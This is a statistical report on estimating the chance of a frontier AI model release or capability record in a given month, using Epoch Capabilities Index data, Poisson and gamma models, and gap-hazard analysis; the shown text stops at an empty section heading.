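# Estimating the chance of a major AI release or capability jump in a given month

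## The question and what counts as a frontier event

Forecasting frontier AI releases means estimating the probability that an artificial intelligence (AI) system that matches or beats the best ones in use will be released within a stated period. Forecasters usually start from a base rate, which is how often an event has happened in comparable past periods, and then ask whether the coming period differs from those. This method suits events that recur and that everyone recognises. New AI systems appear often enough, but people disagree about which ones matter, so forecasters first need to define which ones to count.

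A forecaster working on 4 December 2026 has to estimate whether the next month will bring a notable frontier release, and whether that release will be a major jump or continue a years-long upward trend. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all released new top models within ten days in November, but that doesn't settle the first question, because "notable" has no fixed meaning. Almost every month has a release that meets a loose definition, while half a year can pass without one that meets a strict definition.

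### Laboratories, models and benchmarks

A frontier laboratory is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. Three firms fit that description with little dispute: OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT and the GPT models behind it; Anthropic, which makes Claude; and Google, whose DeepMind division makes Gemini. A model is the trained program, and each laboratory sells several at once, from large and expensive to small and cheap. *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), a roundup on the technical blog TecAdmin, lists Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at $8 per million tokens of input (tokens are the units of text by which laboratories charge) and its small Claude Haiku 5.5 at $0.10 for shorter prompts. A model is released when outside customers can use it.

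A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* reports that Fable 5.2 scored 69.9% on FrontierSWE v2, a software engineering benchmark, against 65.5% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 61.2% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. On AutomationBench, which tests business workflows, Carbon came first with 53.9% and Fable 5.2 came second with 51.4%. Deciding which model is best therefore requires choosing a benchmark or a way to combine several.

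Combining benchmarks also gives forecasters a record several years long, which one test cannot provide. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, finds that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, meaning that the best models score too close to full marks for the test to separate them.

### How the ECI turns many scores into one

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from Epoch AI, combines each model's results on many benchmarks into a single score (more than fifty benchmarks, according to Globaia, a site that charts Epoch's data). If an old model took only an easy test and another model took only a hard one, the index can still compare them through a third model that took both.

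Epoch AI assumes that a model's expected score on a benchmark follows an S-shaped logistic curve, which in its simplest form is

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and a is the steepness of the curve. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should get half marks. Nobody sets the difficulties by hand. A statistical fit finds the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that together best match the scores of all the models at once.

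On a hypothetical benchmark with difficulty 150 and slope 0.2, a model at 150 should score 50%, one at 160 about 88%, one at 170 about 98%, and one at 180 nearly 100%. Going from 150 to 160 raises the score by about 38 percentage points, but going from 170 to 180 raises it by only about 2, because the benchmark is nearly saturated. Differences between strong models therefore show up mainly on harder benchmarks.

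The units are arbitrary. Epoch set the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in June 2024, scores 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 scores 150. Only differences between scores are meaningful, and in theory a ten-point gain is equally impressive anywhere on the scale. When Epoch launched the index, it found that a five-point gain corresponded to roughly a doubling of the METR time horizon, which measures the length of tasks, in human working time, that a model can complete.

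Each score also has an error range. In Epoch AI's table of 1 September 2026, the top model, Claude Fable 5, scores 162.48, with a 90% interval from 159.33 to 165.76. GPT-5.5 Pro is second at 161.71, well inside that interval. The record holder is therefore the model with the highest central estimate, which may not be the more capable of the two.

Epoch scores a model only if it has at least four benchmark results. It combines its own test runs with results from independent leaderboards and developers, partly because developers may report only their flattering results. A company can still inflate its model's score by training towards particular benchmarks, and a highly specialised model may score low despite being very good at its speciality.

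### Four events and their counts

In this report, the frontier is the highest capability score of any model released so far. A frontier event is whatever event the forecaster chooses to estimate, defined by a stated counting rule. People commonly use four such rules but seldom state them.

- A new model is any separately named model that a leading laboratory makes available to the public, small and cheap versions included.
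- A flagship release is a public model that scores above every earlier model from the same laboratory.
- A record release is a public model that scores above every earlier model from any laboratory on a named index.
- A change of leader is a record release by a different company from the one that held the record before.

For the last three, several releases by one company on the same day count once. If "leading laboratory" means OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, the only companies to hold the ECI record between March 2023 and September 2026, then Epoch's September table gives these counts for the first eight months of 2026:

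| Event | Count, 1 January to 1 September 2026 | Made up of |
|---|---|---|
| New model | 25 | OpenAI 11, Anthropic 7, Google 7 |
| Flagship release | 9 | Anthropic 4, OpenAI 3, Google 2 |
| Record release | 4 | GPT-5.3 Codex, GPT-5.4 Pro, GPT-5.5 Pro, Claude Fable 5 |
| Change of leader | 1 | Claude Fable 5, taking the record from OpenAI |

For the same companies, months and data, the most generous rule gives a count 25 times as high as the strictest. Even under the generous rule, a month can pass without an event, since none of the 25 new models came out in January.

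Other tallies of new models differ in detail but are similar in scale. Amar Ujala's *एआई की रेस हुई तेज* (2026), a Hindi newspaper report, adds Meta to the three companies and lists 44 models by 18 November: 14 from OpenAI, 12 from Anthropic, 11 from Google and 7 from Meta. Twelve of them came out in the six weeks after 7 October. The OpenAI list includes GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 but omits their more powerful Pro versions, both of which set ECI records. A forecaster who used that list as the set of candidates would have missed half of the year's record-setting releases up to September.

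Keenable's *From one frontier model every 17 days to one every 4* (2026) covers ten laboratories and lists 21 releases in 2023, 55 in 2024, 84 in 2025 and 55 by the end of July 2026. Software compiled the report from web sources with no human check, so the exact figures deserve some caution, but all of these tallies show dozens of models a year.

The flagship rule goes by score, whereas companies and journalists usually call a model a flagship because its maker presents it as its best. Google's highest-scoring model in the September table was Gemini 3.7 Flash, from the line that Google sells as fast and inexpensive, so the rule counts a model that a rule based on labels would exclude.

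Record releases come at a slower and fairly steady pace. Epoch's table lists 13 from 12 September 2024 to 9 June 2026. The period starts with the release of OpenAI's first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. The average gap between record releases is 53 days. The shortest was 16 days, between Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, and the longest was 104 days, after o1.

The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* covers the same history by how long models held the lead. GPT-4 led for about a year after March 2023, o1 for a little over three months, and the median model since then for about seven weeks. The Decoder writes that the lead "changed hands" 17 times from February 2024, but that count includes each time OpenAI overtook itself. In Epoch's table, the leading company changed nine times between GPT-4 and Claude Fable 5. Globaia counts 12 changes, using a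 later copy of the data in which the frontier is at 174. If the earlier history is the same in both copies, three of those changes have happened since June.

All of this holds for one index, and a monthly base rate taken from it does not carry over to another. Keenable's report also lists 27 record holders on a different index, where the average gap over the latest five records was about 16 days at the end of 2025 and 28 days in July 2026. On the ECI, the same average was about 48 days and 41 days at those times.

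### Cases that test the definitions

DeepSeek-R1 is the standard example of a release that set no record but reached people who had never followed AI. The Chinese company DeepSeek released it on 20 January 2025. Its ECI score is 139.72, about three points below the 142.67 of o1, which OpenAI had released a month before. The gap is one of the clearer ones in the data, since the two models' 90% intervals don't quite overlap (R1's ends at 140.81 and o1's starts at 140.92). R1 would count as a flagship release if the list of leading laboratories included DeepSeek, but its score doesn't explain the attention it received. Someone who uses "notable" to mean widely noticed needs a measure of attention, such as news coverage, and a base rate for that measure.

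OpenAI's o3-pro, by contrast, took the record in June 2025 by less than half a point, scoring 147.51 against 147.06 for o3. GPT-5 Pro later passed GPT-5 by even less, 0.29 points. Both are record releases, but few people would call either a jump. To count as a major capability jump, a release must also show a gain above a threshold that the forecaster sets in advance.

Whether GPT-6 Astra counts as the "best" model depends on the index. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, puts it first on the ECI, Epoch's general index, with a record 166, ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 at 164. Astra also set a record of 170 on Epoch's mathematics version of the index, but on the software engineering version it scored 164 and Fable 5.1 scored 167. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra vs. Claude Fable 5.1* gives both models 53 on a rival general index. Astra's successor,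 GPT-6.2 Astra, also had mixed results. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, ranked it first overall on their own benchmark but judged it bad at software engineering.

November 2026 puts all four rules under strain at once. TecAdmin lists eight models between 9 and 18 November:

- 9 November: Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2
- 10 November: Gemini 4 Carbon
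- 12 November: Gemini 4 Hydrogen
- 16 November: Qwen4-Max, from the Chinese company Alibaba
- 17 November: GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol
- 18 November: Gemini 4 Neon

Seven new models came from the three leading laboratories. The public count excludes Mythos 5.2 because Anthropic offers it only to selected organisations (Goel, *Anthropic launches Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 with faster AI capabilities*). The makers of the remaining six described three of them as flagships: Fable 5.2, Carbon and GPT-6.2 Astra.

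The records are fewer still. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, names those two models as the pair at the top of the ECI. Fable 5.2 came out first, so it must have passed every model before it. GPT-6.2 Astra made a second record only if it passed Fable 5.2 as well. (Hong also tried both on real work from Epoch's own office, along with four other models, and none met the standard that Epoch expects of an employee. A record on the index is no certificate of usefulness.)

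Depending on the rule, the ten days contained six events, three events, or one or two. If the question is whether a given month will have at least one record, the ten days count as a single yes, so the monthly chance depends on how records cluster as well as how many there are.

The choice of date can also change the order of events. Google gave cyber defenders a preview of Gemini 4 Carbon in late October and opened it to everyone on 10 November, one day after Fable 5.2 came out. The trade site PYMNTS reported that Fable 5.2, with a score of 65, had moved past Carbon on the Artificial Analysis index. That ordering treats Carbon as the earlier model and Google as the previous leader. By date of general availability, Carbon came second with a lower score and so never led the index.

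### Scores that change after the fact

Past ECI scores can change, and so can the list of past record holders. Epoch fits all the data jointly, so a new model or benchmark can shift the scores of old models that nobody has retested. New benchmarks arrive regularly. Epoch AI's newsletter *The Epoch Brief* (2026) announced 13 additions to the institute's collection on 8 July, seven of which feed into the index. The scoring rules can change too. By March 2026, according to the news site AIGazine, Epoch had stopped scoring each setting of a model separately and begun to take the strongest result across all settings.

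Claude Fable 5 shows the size of the effect. When it took the record in June 2026, ProPakistani (2026) reported its score as 161 and that of GPT-5.5 Pro as 160. Epoch's table of 1 September lists them at 162.48 and 161.71. Both scores rose by between one and two points, and Fable 5 kept its lead. But a shift of that size is larger than the margins by which o3-pro and GPT-5 Pro count as records. If a later fit lowered o3-pro by half a point relative to o3, one of the 13 records would disappear, and the gaps before and after it would merge into one longer gap.

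Corrections to scores can also add records. In the September table, Claude Opus 4.6 scores 154.98, and GPT-5.2 Pro, which held the record when Opus 4.6 came out, scores 155.07. A correction of a tenth of a point would put Opus 4.6 ahead. But OpenAI released GPT-5.3 Codex, which scores 156.22, on the same day as Opus 4.6, so the correction would add a record only for a forecaster who counts each company separately, not for one who counts only the best model of each day.

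None of this makes the overall count unreliable. A revision might turn 13 records into 12 or 14, which hardly alters the average pace. Such a change matters much more when the answer to a question about a single month depends on one narrow margin.

### What makes the question answerable

Two people can bet on a frontier event only if they would agree afterwards on whether it happened, so they must first settle the event, the index, the date rule and the source. For example, they could bet on whether, between 4 December 2026 and 3 January 2027, any laboratory will make generally available a model whose ECI score, as Epoch AI displays it on 1 February 2027, is higher than that of every model released before it.

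"Generally available" should mean that a customer can buy access without individual approval. This excludes Mythos 5.2 and dates Carbon to 10 November. A model that began as a restricted preview before 4 December can still count if its maker opens it to everyone during the window.

The source should be someone other than the laboratory, as the launch of GPT-6.2 Astra shows. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that OpenAI put Astra 5.5 points ahead of Fable 5.2 on a test of professional work. But Astra's score covered all 122 tasks and Fable's only 113, because the leaderboard had excluded nine in which a fallback model was used. The comparison may well be fair, but it is a single benchmark selected by OpenAI, which had the most to gain from the result.

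The reading date of 1 February gives Epoch time to collect the four results that a score requires. Posts about Fable 5's record were circulating a week after its release on 9 June, but a model released on 30 December may take longer. The date also fixes which edition of the index counts, so a revision in March cannot reverse the answer.

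## The chance of a record release in the next month

A forecaster betting on the month from 4 December 2026 can start from how often record releases have come in the past. Epoch AI's table of 1 September 2026 gives an exact score and date for every model, so it makes sense to make the full estimate from that edition first, then add the autumn's releases.

### Thirteen records in 24 months

| Record release | Company | Date | ECI | 90% interval | Days since previous record |
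|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | OpenAI | 12 Sep 2024 | 136.64 | 132.97–138.02 | 84 |
| o1 | OpenAI | 17 Dec 2024 | 142.67 | 140.92–143.72 | 96 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google | 31 Mar 2025 | 144.63 | 142.62–147.29 | 104 |
| o3 | OpenAI | 16 Apr 2025 | 147.06 | 145.34–148.51 | 16 |
| o3-pro | OpenAI | 10 Jun 2025 | 147.51 | 145.97–151.30 | 55 |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | 7 Aug 2025 | 150.00 | fixed | 58 |
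| GPT-5 Pro | OpenAI | 7 Oct 2025 | 150.29 | 148.88–152.47 | 61 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | 18 Nov 2025 | 153.06 | 151.28–155.05 | 42 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | OpenAI | 11 Dec 2025 | 155.07 | 153.04–157.24 | 23 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | OpenAI | 5 Feb 2026 | 156.22 | 153.70–159.65 | 56 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | OpenAI | 5 Mar 2026 | 158.55 | 156.10–161.24 | 28 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | OpenAI | 23 Apr 2026 | 161.71 | 158.95–164.88 | 49 |
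| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | 9 Jun 2026 | 162.48 | 159.33–165.76 | 47 |

Only o1-mini and o1 beat the previous record holder by more than the error ranges. The other eleven count as records based only on their central estimates.

Epoch marks records in two separate series, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Five non-reasoning models released after o1-mini, from a September 2024 version of Gemini 1.5 Pro to GPT-4.5 in February 2025, set records only in their own series, so the count of 13 excludes them. Including them would raise the count to 18 and the monthly chance from 42% to 53%.

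The window covers the 24 months from 1 September 2024 to 31 August 2026. It includes the last 83 days, when nobody set a record, because time without a record is also evidence. Measuring only from the first record to the last gives the average gap of 53 days and a monthly chance of 44%, which is slightly too high. The start date also pushes the estimate up, since September 2024 was chosen because a record fell in it. Starting in October instead leaves 12 records in 23 months and a chance of 41%, so neither the start nor the end of the window changes the estimate much.

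### From a rate to a probability

Thirteen records in 24 months is an average of 0.54 a month. This average could exceed one for more frequent events, so it has to be converted into the chance of at least one record in a month.

The usual tool is the Poisson process, a model in which events arrive at a constant average rate, regardless of when the last one came. Suppose we cut a month into n equal slices, each so short that it can hold at most one record. If r is the monthly rate, each slice has a record with probability r/n, and the chance that all n slices are empty is (1 − r/n)^n. As the slices get shorter, this number approaches e^(−r), where e is about 2.718. The chance of at least one record is the remainder:

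P = 1 − e^(−r)

With r = 0.54, the chance of an empty month is 58% and the chance of at least one record is 42%.

Counting months is simpler. Each of the 13 records fell in a different calendar month, so 13 of the 24 months, or 54%, had one. That is 12 percentage points above the Poisson answer from the same data.

With one slice per month, the calculation gives 54%, the same as the direct count. It gives 47% with two slices, 44% with four and 42% with thirty. The estimate falls because one slice per month, like the direct count, corresponds to no month having more than one record, while more slices allow several. In a Poisson process at this rate, about one month in ten has two or more records, which leaves more months with none. Thirteen records scattered at random over 24 months would fill about ten months on average, and the chance that no two would share a month is only about 2%.

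Part of this comes from where the month boundaries fall. Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 came out 16 days apart, but they count towards different months because 1 April fell between them. A 30-day window moved across the two years one day at a time avoids this effect, and it contains a record 50% of the time. The other eight points or so arise because the records were more evenly spaced than a Poisson process would usually produce. If you expect the even spacing to continue, an estimate closer to 50% is reasonable, and it should also depend on how long ago the last record was. An estimate closer to 42% is reasonable if you think 13 records are too few to establish a pattern.

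### How much 13 events can tell

Even if the Poisson model is right, 13 events give only a rough estimate of the rate. A Poisson count typically varies by about its square root, which here is 3.6, so the same rate could easily have produced 10 or 16 records.

A Bayesian calculation turns this into a range for the rate. It starts with a prior, which states how plausible each possible rate was before the data came in, and multiplies it by the likelihood, which states how well each rate explains the data. For 13 events in 24 months, the likelihood of a rate r is proportional to

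r^13 × e^(−24r)

The Jeffreys prior, a conventional choice when the forecaster has no other information, is proportional to r^(−1/2) for a Poisson rate. The product is

r^12.5 × e^(−24r)

which is the shape of a gamma distribution with parameters 13.5 and 24. In effect, the prior adds half an event to the count (which also keeps the estimate above zero for events that have never happened).

The middle 90% of this distribution runs from 0.34 to 0.84 records a month, which the Poisson formula converts to a monthly chance of 29% to 57%. Averaging over the whole distribution gives 1 − (24/25)^13.5, which is again 42%. That is the best single estimate under this model, but the data are also consistent with 35% or 50%.

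The range covers only random variation, assuming that record releases happen at a constant rate and have been counted correctly. If the pace has changed, the real uncertainty is larger, and the estimate depends on which months are included.

### Which months to count

A long window contains more events, but the older ones may come from a time when the field moved at a different pace. A short window is more relevant and noisier. These are the results for four windows, all ending in August 2026:

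| Window starts | Months | Records | Records a month | Monthly chance | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | 42 | 18 | 0.43 | 35% | 25–46% |
| April 2024 | 29 | 16 | 0.55 | 42% | 30–56% |
| September 2024 | 24 | 13 | 0.54 | 42% | 29–57% |
| September 2025 | 12 | 7 | 0.58 | 44% | 26–65% |

The longest window adds five records: GPT-4 in March 2023, Claude 3 Opus in February 2024, GPT-4 Turbo in April, GPT-4o in May and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June. The 352-day gap between the first two accounts for most of the drop from 42% to 35%.

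The gap looks like part of a slower period, when fewer companies could build a model at GPT-4's level, so it arguably shouldn't count toward the current rate. At the later pace of 0.54 records a month, a gap that long would have a chance of about 1 in 500. That figure overstates how surprising the gap is, because the gap was picked for being the most unusual in the data, but 1 in 500 is low enough to allow for some of that bias.

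The index scores also suggest that the pace of progress changed, but sources differ on when. Epoch AI finds that growth in the best score sped up by 90% in April 2024. The September table instead gives separate trends for reasoning and other models, with the frontier gaining 14 points a year since September 2024 and non-reasoning models only 6. Counting records from either date gives the same chance, 42%.

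(Faster growth in the score doesn't by itself mean more frequent records. The frontier could gain 14 points a year in two large steps or in twenty small ones, and the monthly chance of a record would be very different in the two cases.)

I would not go shorter than 12 months either.

 Seven records already leave the monthly chance anywhere between 26% and 65%, and a six-month window would rest on three or four.

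### From one month to a year

If the chance of an event in one month is p, and the months are independent with the same p, then the chance of at least one event in n months is

1 − (1 − p)^n

The term (1 − p)^n is the chance that no event occurs in any of the n months. For record releases, p = 42%, so the chance of at least one is 66% over two months, 80% over three and more than 99% over a year.

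The conversion matters more for rarer events. In the same 24 months the record passed to a different company six times. Google set two records and Anthropic set one. The same method gives:

| Event | Count in 24 months | Within a month | Within three months | Within a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any record release | 13 | 42% | 80% | over 99% |
| Change of leader | 6 | 22% | 53% | 95% |
| Record by Google | 2 | 8% | 22% | 63% |
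| Record by Anthropic | 1 | 4% | 12% | 39% |

A record by Google is unlikely in any given month but more likely than not within a year, because a year offers twelve chances. Any event with a monthly chance above about 5.6% has a better than even chance of happening within twelve months. So a forecaster can be right to say "probably not next month" every month for a year and still expect the event within that year.

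Multiplying or dividing by the number of months is a common shortcut, but it is roughly accurate only for small probabilities. Multiplying a 42% monthly chance by three gives 126%. Dividing Google's 63% annual chance by twelve gives 5%, but the monthly chance is 8%. An annual chance P corresponds to a monthly chance of 1 − (1 − P)^(1/12).

The formula also doesn't show how uncertain p is. With only two events, the gamma calculation gives a range of 25% to 94% for the chance of a Google record within a year. An error in the estimated rate shifts the chance for all twelve months in the same direction, so it doesn't average out over a longer period.

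### Adding the autumn of 2026

Since the September table, three more releases appear to have set records, and a fourth may have. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September, according to 9to5Mac's *Anthropic upgrades Claude with new Fable 5.1 model, details here* (2026). OpenAI began rolling out GPT-6 Astra two days later, according to AFP's *OpenAI Begins Rollout of New Powerful AI Model GPT-6 Astra* (2026). Lee's scores for them, 164 and 166, are both above Claude Fable 5's 162.48. Claude Fable 5.2 followed on 9 November, and Epoch AI scored it at 174, five points above Astra's updated score of 169.

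The uncertain case is GPT-6.2 Astra, released on 17 November. Zvi wrote in *AI #195*, an issue of his weekly AI newsletter, that it matches Fable 5.2 on the ECI, so whether it set a record depends on a fraction of a point. Globaia counts 12 changes of leader, compared with nine up to June. GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.2 explain two of the three extra changes. A narrow win for GPT-6.2 Astra could explain the third, but a revision of older scores could explain it just as well.

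Claude Opus 5.5 did not set a record. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) presented it on 22 September as "the new leading model", but Epoch still listed GPT-6 Astra as the record holder when Fable 5.2 arrived. There was no sign of a newer record by early December, when Zvi's *AI #197* still called GPT-6.2 Astra the latest frontier model.

Three additions bring the total to 16 records in the 27 months from September 2024 to November 2026. This raises the rate from 0.54 to 0.59 records a month and the monthly chance of a record from 42% to 45%, with a 90% range of 32% to 58%. Counting GPT-6.2 Astra as well would raise the chance to 47%. Fable 5.1 could also be excluded, since its margin over Fable 5 was small and the two scores come from different editions of the index. Without either model, the chance is 43%. A direct count gives 56%, since 15 of the 27 months had a record. Including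 Astra or excluding Fable 5.1 wouldn't change that figure, because September and November each had another record.

The spacing between records changed more than their rate did. The shortest gap fell from 16 days to two, and September became the first month in the series with two records. This followed 84 days without a record. At the old rate, the expected number of records between September and November was 1.6, and the chance of three or more was about 22%, so the busy autumn does not discredit the earlier estimate.

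The estimates for single companies did worse. Anthropic had set one record in 24 months, which implied a 12% chance of another within the next three months, and it then set two. A surprise like this is likely across several companies, but a rate based on one event is very unreliable.

Epoch also changed its scoring method in November. Barry (2026), in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, explains that the new method gives better-justified error ranges and allows direct comparisons between models. For example, Epoch AI now gives GPT-6 Astra a 72% chance of being more capable than Opus 5.5 and a 99% chance of being more capable than Fable 5.1. A forecaster could use such figures to count only the records that are probably real improvements. The new method moved scores by about one point on average for models stronger than GPT-4, which is enough to reorder the closest pairs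 in the old table, so a list that joins the September table to the November scores is provisional.

For the month starting 4 December, 45% is a reasonable first estimate. An estimate that gives weight to the even spacing of earlier records could be a few points higher.

### Forecasts of how many models will be built

Most published forecasts of model numbers estimate how many models will exceed a given amount of training compute, rather than the chance of a record release. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that a developer uses to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). These counts matter to governments because some rules apply only to models above a compute threshold. The European Union's AI Act sets one at 10^25 FLOP, and the AI Diffusion Framework, which the Biden administration issued in its last days, set one at 10^26.

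Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, start from the total supply of compute and work down to individual models. They assume that the compute used for AI grows about 4.1-fold a year, an average of two estimates, 3.4-fold and 6.3-fold, that gives the lower one three times as much weight. They then assign 40% of the compute to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028. Finally, they divide the training compute among models of different sizes, following the pattern of 2017 to 2023, when each tenfold step up in model size received roughly 8 to 13 times as much compute.

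The number of models in each size class is estimated by dividing the class's total training compute by the compute per model. In 2023, for example, the models within a factor of ten of the largest one used about 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP in total, enough for six models of 2 × 10^25 each. Kumar and Manning also have to guess what share of a year's training compute goes into the largest model, and they let it vary between 5% and 50%. They forecast a median of 165 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028 (90% range 103 to 306) and 81 above 10^26 (90% range 45 to 148). When they wrote, in April 2025, there were about 30 models above 10^25 and about 2 above 10^26.

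Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects the size of the largest training run from investment, hardware prices and training time, then draws the sizes of other models from the historical distribution of sizes below the largest. The median scenario has around 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. For 2030, the conservative scenario has 61 and the aggressive one 528. The difference comes mainly from assumptions about investment and about how many developers stay near the frontier.

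These totals rise steeply because the threshold is fixed while training runs grow. Record counts needn't rise in the same way, because each record release has to beat the last one. Epoch's forecast counts training runs, whereas the record table counts released models. DeepSeek-R1 and the DeepSeek-V3 model it was built on therefore count as one in the forecast, while GPT-5 and GPT-5 Pro count as two in the table.

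The closest match to a record release is Kumar and Manning's moving threshold, which counts the models released each year with training compute within a factor of ten of the largest run so far. Their median forecast stays at 14 to 16 a year through 2028, with a 90% range of 6 to 35. If such models arrived as a Poisson process at 15 a year, the chance of at least one in a given month would be 71%. Epoch's median scenario is 11 a year by 2030, which would give 60%. Both figures are well above the 45% for a record release, as expected, because a company can use nearly as much compute as the leader without setting a record.

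## Whether the time since the last release changes the chance

The 45% estimate is the same however long the current record has stood. The records up to June 2026 were more evenly spaced than the Poisson model predicts, so a forecaster might do better by taking that time into account.

### How even the gaps are

The 12 gaps between the 13 records in Epoch AI's September table are 96, 104, 16, 55, 58, 61, 42, 23, 56, 28, 49 and 47 days. The mean is 53 days. The standard deviation, which measures how far the gaps typically lie from the mean, is about 26 days.

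Dividing the standard deviation of the gaps between records by their mean gives the coefficient of variation, here about 0.5. The coefficient is 0 for perfectly regular events, 1 for a Poisson process, and above 1 for events that come in bursts with long silences between them. By this measure, the timing of records is about halfway between perfectly regular and random.

If the gaps followed a Poisson model with a mean of 53 days, about one in six would be shorter than ten days, but the shortest of the 12 was 16 days. Twelve gaps from that model would be at least this even only about once in 150 tries. This is decent evidence against the Poisson model, though some of the evenness depends on records set by very small margins. Without o3-pro and GPT-5 Pro, four gaps of about two months merge into two of more than three months, and the coefficient of variation rises to about 0.6.

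### The chance at different points in a gap

Regular gaps imply that a record becomes more likely as time passes since the last one. The hazard is the chance that an event happens in the next short period, given that it has not happened yet. A Poisson process has a constant hazard. A forecaster can estimate the hazard for records by taking all the gaps that lasted to a certain day and counting how many ended in the next 30 days. The last column below also includes the gaps of 84, 2 and 67 days before the three autumn records.

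| Days since the last record | Gaps that ended, of the 12 to June 2026 | Gaps that ended, of the 15 to November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 30 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 4 of 15 (27%) |
| 31 to 60 | 6 of 9 (67%) | 6 of 11 (55%) |
| 61 to 90 | 1 of 3 (33%) | 3 of 5 (60%) |
| 91 to 120 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |

In the original 12 gaps, the chance of a record was 25% in the first 30 days and, if none had come by then, 67% in the next 30. The Poisson model gives 43% for both. But twelve gaps are too few to establish a difference of that size. The 90% range is 7% to 53% for the first figure and 34% to 90% for the second, and both include 43%.

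The autumn records weakened the pattern. Two of the three new gaps lasted more than 30 days, and both also passed day 60, although the earlier gaps had suggested that a gap reaching day 30 had a two-in-three chance of ending by day 60. The two-day gap in September is even harder to reconcile with a regular process. A gamma distribution with the same mean and coefficient of variation as the 12 gaps would produce a gap that short about once in 50,000 gaps, compared with about once in 27 for a Poisson process.

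The two-day gap may not be real, though, because Claude Fable 5.1's record is in doubt. Lee gave GPT-5.6 Sol a score of 162, up from 161.06 in the September table, which suggests that scores rose by about a point between the two editions. If Claude Fable 5's score rose by the same amount, Fable 5.1 beat it by only about half a point. Without that record, the gaps of 84 and 2 days become a single gap of 86 days.

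The next gap, of 67 days, also depends on a small difference in scores. In October, Epoch AI listed Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra as tied for first. If Opus 5.5 had scored slightly higher when it came out on 22 September, there would have been two gaps, of 19 and 48 days.

### What this means for 4 December

A forecaster applying the hazard needs the date of the current record. That date is 17 November if GPT-6.2 Astra narrowly passed Claude Fable 5.2, and 9 November if it didn't. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* claims only that its new models "come close to or outperform" other leading models on several benchmarks.

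The rival index points to the earlier date. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) scores GPT-6.2 Astra at 62, five points above GPT-6 Astra and three below Fable 5.2. But the two indices have disagreed before, over GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1.

By 4 December the record is therefore 17 or 25 days old, and the month ends on day 47 or day 55. The next table shows how many gaps lasted at least 17 days and ended by day 47, and how many lasted at least 25 days and ended by day 55. The last column gives the same chance from the gamma distribution, which smooths out random variation in individual gaps.

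| Record dates from | Using the 12 gaps | Using the 15 gaps | Gamma distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 November | 4 of 11 (36%) | 4 of 13 (31%) | 45% |
| 9 November | 5 of 10 (50%) | 5 of 12 (42%) | 54% |

A difference of a day or two can noticeably change the simple counts. The 36% (4 of 11) includes a 47-day gap, which would end on the last day of the month, but excludes a 49-day gap. The figure would be 27% if the month were one day shorter and 45% if it were two days longer. The 90% range for 4 of 11 is about 13% to 65%.

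All six figures lie between 31% and 54%, and the Poisson estimate of 45% is near the middle, so elapsed time gives little reason to change that estimate on this date. It would matter more at other times. Only 4 of the 15 gaps between records ended within 30 days, but 7 of the 10 that lasted at least 45 days ended within the next 30.

### Why releases bunch together and records don't

OpenAI and Anthropic both released new models on 5 February 2026, and again in September, two days apart. Some releases would fall this close together even if the companies weren't racing each other.

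The September table lists 18 release days for the three leading laboratories between January and July 2026 (six for OpenAI, seven for Anthropic and five for Google), counting 5 February twice because two companies released that day. All but one of the 18 were Tuesdays or Thursdays. Those seven months had only 61 Tuesdays and Thursdays, so if each company had chosen among them at random, two companies would have shared a day about 1.6 times on average. They shared only 5 February, so that coincidence needs no special explanation.

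The number of companies also matters. In the personal newsletter *The Release Clock*, Segreto (2026) counted 67 flagship releases by seven companies from March 2023 to July 2026. The average gap between releases across all seven fell from 38 days in 2023 to 8 days in 2026. Segreto attributes much of the fall to more companies releasing models, since each company still releases one only every month or two. When many independent schedules overlap, the combined releases look much like a Poisson process, with clusters and lulls, even if every company keeps a regular schedule.

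A cluster of releases usually produces one record or none, because a model must beat every earlier one to set a record. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex both came out on 5 February, but only GPT-5.3 Codex, which scored higher, counted as a record. In July, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 both came within a point and a half of Fable 5 without passing it, so the month had no record. The September pair, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, produced two records only because Fable 5.1, the weaker model, came out first.

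Each record also raises the score that the next one must beat. The frontier rises by about two points in an average gap. A model that would have set a record last week may fall short this week, and its maker then needs more time to improve it. Very short gaps are therefore less common than they would be if each release had the same chance of setting a record.

### What sets the spacing

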